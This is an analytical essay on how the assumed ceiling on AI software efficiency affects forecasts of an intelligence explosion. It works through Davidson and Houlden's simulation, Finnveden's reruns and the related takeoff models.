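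In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect large savings in computation. They argue that just giving a search more computation fails in nearly every realistic field, and that progress comes from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and shortcuts that reduce how much a program has to search. A system can also store solutions it has already found. But learned knowledge can beat rules that experts wrote, as it did in the chess program Stockfish.

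Copying already gives AI an advantage over people, who each have to learn everything from scratch. If one training run of 10^28 FLOP supplied a million ASARA workers, as Davidson and Houlden's figures imply, training would take 10^22 FLOP per worker, a hundred times less than the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Measured by training compute per worker, AI could therefore exceed the brain's efficiency without any new learning method.

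Knowledge written in or copied helps less with research, which aims to find out what nobody yet knows. It could save AI researchers the years people spend reaching the frontier, but they would still need experiments to go further. This suggests that AI could be far more efficient than the brain at established skills, but it is much less certain that the same holds for discovery.

### Paradigm shifts after automation

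Daniel Kokotajlo takes an intermediate position in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of deep learning, because many supposed limits have fallen in the past decade. He still finds it plausible that there are gaps in data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example) and continual learning (the ability to keep learning while at work). He would not be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance to human level in either, though he thinks both gaps might close within a few years.

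Closing the first gap would save less computation than data. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on ten trillion tokens uses 10^13 FLOP per token, while a brain uses about 10^15 FLOP on each of its 10^9 seconds of experience. A method that learned like the brain would need 10,000 times fewer examples but use 100 times as much computation on each one, for a net saving of 100 times, or 2 OOMs. Even a large gain in data efficiency may therefore raise effective compute only modestly.

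Kokotajlo doesn't think AI needs either ability before it can automate research. Developers could compensate by pooling what all their deployed systems learn, updating the models regularly and giving them very large files of notes. He expects paradigm shifts of this kind to follow soon after automation speeds up research. He also suspects that takeoff could be extremely fast if AI arrives later, because developers would own far more chips by then and the first successful methods would probably waste computation. A wasteful ASARA would also start further below the software ceiling.

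A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expected perhaps 1 to 3 OOMs of software improvement, about 2 of them over 6 to 12 months, before progress had to wait for new hardware. Like Erdil and Barnett's forecast, this is an estimate of where progress would stall, not of the ceiling.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the present paradigm from true paradigm shifts. They describe a fairly broad consensus that today's method of pretraining a large Transformer and then fine-tuning it is not enough for human-level AI. They count continual learning and better working memory as evolutions, and many researchers are already pursuing both. By this definition, both of Kokotajlo's gaps might close without a paradigm shift. A true shift would be something like a completely new architecture or a replacement for the current way of optimising networks. Genewein and colleagues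 think researchers are likely to turn to one when they run out of improvements to the old approach.

The report suggests that a shift to a different kind of AI might bring large gains in data or energy efficiency, perhaps through analog computing or chips that imitate neurons. Gains that need new chips wouldn't raise a ceiling that assumes fixed hardware. Other changes might raise it, such as training a system from the start by trial and error, giving it an explicit model of the world, or escaping some mathematical limit on what present networks can compute. The report doesn't estimate the size of any of these gains and calls predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible".

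Some investors and researchers are already acting on the possibility that a different kind of AI could do better. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes work on world models, pure reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Gwern's *LLM Catapult*, by contrast, says deep learning has begun to look like the final paradigm, and describes intelligence as applying enough computation to a search over possible programs. Even if that is right, the upper limit on efficiency could be high, because some ways of searching are vastly more efficient than others.

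Genewein and colleagues recommend studying limits that would hold for any paradigm. Their main theoretical reference is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. They call it the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would need unlimited computation. The theory doesn't specify how many FLOP a real program would need to approximate AIXI, so Cannell and his opponents could both accept it as the ideal and still disagree about that number.

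## How much do forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on the ceiling?

Cannell, Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree about the software ceiling by many orders of magnitude, and no experiment is likely to settle the matter soon. Forecasters can test how much the disagreement matters by running the same model of an intelligence explosion with different ceilings. Davidson and Houlden's simulation suits this test because it is short enough to work through by hand, and anyone can change its inputs online.

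### The simulation line by line

Davidson and Houlden start the clock when a company deploys ASARA and hold the company's chips fixed from then on. The program repeats four lines for every doubling of software. If i counts the doublings so far and D is the time the next one takes, they are:

Software(i+1) = 2 × Software(i)

Time(i+1) = Time(i) + D(i)

D(i+1) = D(i) × 2^(p × (1/r(i) − 1))

r(i+1) = r(i) − r0/N

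The first line doubles software, the second advances the clock, and the third uses r, the returns to software R&D, to set the length of the next doubling. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes as long as the last. If p is 0.3, each doubling is about 11% shorter than the last when r is 2.4 and about 5% longer when r is 0.8.

The fourth line represents the ceiling. It lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, from r0 at the start to zero after N doublings, where N is the distance to the ceiling. As r approaches zero, doubling times grow without limit, so software never passes the ceiling.

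The exponent p measures how much the pace of research rises when AI labour grows. The simpler equation for software progress treated research effort as one quantity with an exponent of 0.6. The simulation splits effort into labour and computation for experiments and gives each half of that exponent, so p is 0.3. It also halves β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, from 0.5 to 0.25, which leaves r at 1.2.

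The other inputs are the initial speed-up (2 to 32 times, median 8), r0 (0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2) and the distance to the ceiling (6 to 16 OOMs above ASARA). At the median speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. When asked directly how much ASARA would speed up AI progress, five AI researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software supplies half of progress, a fivefold speed-up overall means a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers considered separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. The simulation's equation gives a 15-fold speed-up, because 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. They chose a lower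 median because less capable AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

They then ran the program many times, drawing each input at random from its range. The results are in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. About half of that progress came from software and the rest from growing computation, so three years of progress in one year means six years' worth of software progress.

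| Version of the simulation | 3 years of progress within 1 year | 10 years within 1 year | 3 years within 4 months | 10 years within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With time to retrain models | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Starting from 2025 software | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden round the main results to 60% and 20% and warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously. The second version assumes that each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time must halve, which uses up one doubling of software. This barely changes the results, but the third version does change them, partly because it uses a higher ceiling.

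### Where acceleration stops

Progress accelerates only while r is above 1. Since r falls in equal steps from its starting value, r0, it reaches 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r0 of the distance to the ceiling. That fraction is about 17% for the median r0 of 1.2, 58% for an r0 of 2.4, and 72% for 3.6, the top of the range.

The same reasoning gives the highest speed that software progress reaches. Each doubling of software adds p × (1 − 1/r) to the number of times the pace itself has doubled. Adding up these contributions while r falls from r0 to 1 gives the total number of times the pace doubles before it peaks:

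p × N × (1 − 1/r0 − ln(r0)/r0)

The formula treats the steps as continuous, and the program's separate steps give a peak a few per cent higher.

If p is 0.3 and the ceiling is 37 doublings away, an r0 of 1.2 makes the bracket 0.0147, so the pace doubles 0.16 times and peaks at 1.12 times its starting value. With an r0 of 2.4, the bracket is 0.219 and the pace peaks at 5.4 times its starting value. If the ceiling is 74 doublings away instead, the peaks rise to 1.25 and 29 times the starting pace. N multiplies the whole expression, so doubling the distance to the ceiling squares the peak speed-up, which makes a much bigger difference when r0 is high.

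The importance of the ceiling therefore depends on r0. A forecaster who thinks returns start just above 1 can be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of two in OOMs and still predict nearly the same peak, but the same error would noticeably change the predicted peak for a forecaster who thinks they start at 2.4.

### How many doublings are there in an order of magnitude?

The program measures the distance to the ceiling in doublings of software, but Davidson and Houlden estimated it in orders of magnitude of training efficiency. Converting between the two units matters as much as the estimate, since a change in N has the same effect whatever its cause.

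The middle of their range is 11 OOMs, which would be about 37 doublings, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Elsewhere they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, which would give 73. A footnote in their paper instead treats each OOM as one year of AI progress and assumes four doublings a year, which gives 44.

The published results don't fit the footnote if each OOM counts as only four doublings. At the recent pace, software doubles four times a year and supplies half of overall progress, so software alone needs eight doublings to match one year of overall progress and 80 to match ten. At four doublings per OOM, even a ceiling of 16 OOMs would be only 64 doublings away, so no run could contain ten years of progress, but 18% of them do.

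Lukas Finnveden's test with the online tool also points to eight doublings per OOM. He set r0 to 3.6, high enough for software to cover nearly the whole distance to the ceiling within a year, and left the other inputs unchanged. About 60% of the runs contained ten years of progress. With eight doublings per OOM, the ceiling is 48 to 128 doublings away, and 60% of that range is above 80, the number of doublings in ten years of progress. With 6.6 doublings per OOM, about 40% of the range would be above 80.

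The next table shows how many years of AI progress the four lines of code give for the first year after ASARA, using this conversion, the median speed-up of 8 and a p of 0.3.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | Ceiling 11 OOMs away | Ceiling 16 OOMs away | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | Infinite after 11 months |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.7 | Infinite after 3.3 months |

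When r starts at 0.8, the ceiling hardly matters, because progress slows long before software reaches it. At 1.2, a ceiling ten orders of magnitude higher adds less than two years of progress. At 2.4, software covers more than nine tenths of the distance to the ceiling within the year, so the amount of progress nearly equals the height of the ceiling.

In the middle case, software never gets near the ceiling. Once it has gained three quarters of the 11 OOMs, the next doubling would take about 40 years. The ceiling still affects the first year because the program lowers r from the start, at a rate that depends on the distance to the ceiling.

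### The ceiling also lowers the starting returns

The table holds r0 fixed as the ceiling changes, and the simulation draws the two independently. But Davidson and Houlden had used an estimate of the ceiling to choose r0. They used it in the last of their five adjustments, which lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2. They assumed that the ceiling was about 10 OOMs above current software and that r would fall to zero in equal steps on the way there. On those assumptions, r falls by 0.17 per OOM, or by 0.5 over the three OOMs of progress they expected by 2030.

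If L is the distance from current software to the ceiling in OOMs, the adjustment is

r0 = 1.7 × (1 − 3/L)

A ceiling 6 OOMs away gives an r0 of 0.85, and one 20 OOMs away gives 1.45. The median run therefore accelerates only if the ceiling is more than about 7.3 OOMs above current software. The table keeps Davidson and Houlden's spread of a factor of three on either side of the median. Its last column shows how much software improves after ASARA before the median run starts to slow down.

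| Ceiling above current software (OOMs) | Median r0 | Chance that r0 is above 1 | Acceleration after ASARA (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | 43% | None |
| 10 | 1.2 | 58% | 1.1 |
| 14 | 1.34 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 67% | 5.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's figures are not quite consistent. When they lowered r, they assumed a ceiling 10 OOMs above current software, but the middle of their range for the ceiling is 11 OOMs above ASARA, or 14 OOMs above current software by their estimate. Using 14 in both places would raise the median r0 from 1.2 to 1.34.

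This link makes the forecast more sensitive to the ceiling than the simulation suggests. With a ceiling 20 OOMs above current software, or 17 above ASARA, progress peaks at about 1.5 times its initial pace if r0 stays at 1.2, but at about 4.5 times if r0 rises to 1.45, as the equation requires. A low ceiling has the opposite effect, since it leaves less room for improvement and also lowers the initial returns.

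The third version of the simulation gives some idea of the combined effect. It starts from 2025 software and lets AI speed up research gradually over five years, so r does not need to be lowered in advance. Its median r0 is 1.7, and its ceiling lies 9 to 19 OOMs away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is 32%, against 17% in the comparison run. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson said that the changed inputs mattered more than the gradual start, which on its own makes an explosion slower. Because both inputs changed at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ceiling, but a forecaster who raised the ceiling consistently would change both.

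The equation depends on the assumption that r falls in equal steps. If r instead stays at 1.7 until software is close to its limit, three OOMs of progress before ASARA would not lower it, and no adjustment would be needed.

### Reruns with other ceilings

Finnveden also used the online tool to test which inputs were responsible for the headline results. When he removed only the ceiling, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 60%, which is close to the chance that r0 is above 1. The chance of any larger amount of progress was the same, because software goes to infinity in those runs.

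He then restored the ceiling but kept r constant until software reached it. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was 33%, roughly the 60% chance that returns are high enough multiplied by the 60% chance that the ceiling leaves room for that much progress.

In these tests, the limited room below the ceiling reduces the chance from about 60% to 33%, and the slowdown on the way to the ceiling reduces it further, to 18%. Finnveden explains the second drop by saying that a run needs a little more room and a slightly higher starting r than the bare minimum. For example, the ceiling might have to be at least 11 OOMs away, because the last stretch is slow, and r might have to start above 1.5, so that progress can accelerate before r falls below 1. The first condition has a 50% chance of holding and the second about 40%, so the chance that both hold is about 20%.

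The probability of making three years of progress in one year depends much less on the ceiling. If r stayed at 1, progress would keep its initial pace, and making three years of progress in one would require a speed-up of at least 6. The median speed-up is 8 and the median r0 is 1.2, both slightly more favourable than necessary, so the probability is slightly above 50%. Finnveden found that the fall in r lowers this probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

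After Finnveden corrected the sum of gains beyond the brain, Davidson reran the forecast with a higher ceiling. Davidson raised the upper limit on those gains from 10 OOMs to 16, two more than the corrected sum, in case some of the individual ranges were too low. This raised the top of the total range from 16 OOMs above ASARA to 22. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

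The distance to the ceiling explains much of this pattern. If every OOM in the range is equally likely, the chance that the ceiling is more than 15 OOMs away is only 10% with the original range, compared with 44% with the wider one. Davidson called the higher limit reasonable, though it seemed too high to him, and agreed that a reader who accepted it should raise the probabilities of extreme outcomes.

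Growth in hardware affects the timing of progress more than the total. A reader asked why the simulation leaves out the growth in computation that would probably continue during an explosion. Davidson agreed that progress is roughly proportional to computation, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. But software would then be in the part of the curve where r is below 1 and progress slows, so he guessed that the whole year might contain only about 11 years of progress.

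### Gradual and abrupt limits

Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption about how r falls "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen while software is still far from the ceiling, for instance because large improvements need enormous experiments that a company with fixed chips can't run, or they might stay near their present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

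The median run changes greatly if r stays at 1.2 until software reaches the ceiling, instead of declining gradually. Software then covers the full 11 OOMs in ten and a half months, and the pace just before the end is about 20 times the initial pace. With the gradual decline, the pace peaks at 1.3 times the initial pace. For ceilings 6, 11 and 16 OOMs away, the first year contains 6, 11 and 16 years of progress if r stays constant, but 3.4, 4.4 and 5.2 years if r declines gradually.

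For median returns, forecasts depend more on how progress approaches the limit than on where the limit is. Few arguments about the limit address this. For example, an estimate of how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner does not show whether improvements get harder to find in proportion to the progress already made.

Davidson expects r to fall below 1 well before the ceiling, so he thinks the simulation is too aggressive for runs that start with very high returns. If r started at 4 and the ceiling were 15 OOMs away, the simulation would keep r above 1 for three quarters of the distance, or more than 11 OOMs. If r instead fell below 1 after a few OOMs, moving the ceiling from 15 to 25 OOMs away would make little difference.

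The simulation could also be too cautious, though there is less reason to expect this. A new paradigm could raise r again partway through by giving researchers a fresh set of easy improvements to find. No choice of ceiling reproduces this, because r can only fall in the simulation and a higher ceiling only makes it fall more slowly.

### Superintelligence before the ceiling

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat but "usually don't greatly affect the takeoff to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The modellers define ASI's lead over people by the same rule as a superintelligent AI researcher's, but apply it to virtually all cognitive tasks.

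The finding is partly due to the definition of superintelligence (ASI), which places it a fixed distance above people. The limit on research taste starts to matter only well above the human range, so most runs reach ASI before the limit has much effect.

There is also less runaway growth for the limit to restrain, because taste alone accelerates progress in only 38% of the runs. In the others, AI reaches superintelligence with the help of better coding and more chips, or gets stuck until more chips arrive. According to one reader's summary, the median run takes five years to go from full automation of coding to ASI. Over that period, growth in computation can make up for slower software progress, which can't happen in Davidson and Houlden's model because it holds hardware fixed. The reader also reports that, in the modellers' sensitivity tests, the length of that period depends most on how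 fast taste improves with effective compute.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a different answer when the same kind of milestone comes close to the ceiling. They roughly estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher would be six years of progress above ASARA. That is 48 doublings. With median returns and speed-up, the time to reach it depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Time from ASARA to 48 doublings |
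|---|---|
| 6 OOMs away, gradual approach | Never |
| 11 OOMs away, gradual approach | 26 months |
| 16 OOMs away, gradual approach | 15 months |
| 11 OOMs away, abrupt approach | 9 months |

The AI 2027 scenario's median forecast for a similar interval is eight months. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that.

The two models are closer than the table implies, because adding chips would shorten all the gradual cases. But the finding that limits don't matter before superintelligence holds only if the limit is well above that level and slows progress only late. The AI Futures Project assumes both. If the ceiling were only about one order of magnitude, where Erdil and Barnett estimate progress would stall, software alone would not come close to superintelligence.

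### Which forecasts hold under every ceiling?

If returns to software R&D (r) start clearly below 1, there is no explosion, wherever the ceiling is. The simulated year contains about two years of progress whether the ceiling is 6 OOMs away or does not exist. Only a ceiling so low that software reaches it almost at once would change that figure. Forecasters would therefore learn more from evidence that r is below 1 than from any estimate of the ceiling.

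The forecast of about three years of progress in one year holds for a wide range of ceilings. With median returns and speed-up, a ceiling only 4 OOMs above ASARA still allows 2.8 years of progress. A ceiling of 3 OOMs or less rules out three years by definition. The forecast also assumes that r0 stays at 1.2. A forecaster who puts the ceiling 6 OOMs above current software should lower r0 to 0.85 and would then expect progress to slow from the start.

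The estimated chance of ten years of progress in one year depends on the ceiling. By Finnveden's rule of thumb, a forecaster certain that the ceiling is 16 OOMs above ASARA would put the chance at about 40%, since only the condition on r would still have to be met, while one certain that it is 9 OOMs above would put the chance at zero. Davidson and Houlden's 20% is an average over such cases, so it depends on how they are weighted.

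The same applies to their conclusion that 30 years of progress in one year would take a paradigm shift or 30 OOMs of room, since the highest ceiling they use is 16 OOMs. If the ceiling were 40 OOMs away, the program would produce such a year whenever r started high enough. Without a ceiling, it would do so in about 60% of runs. The conclusion depends on the list of gains beyond the brain and on the judgement that the total is unlikely to be three times larger.
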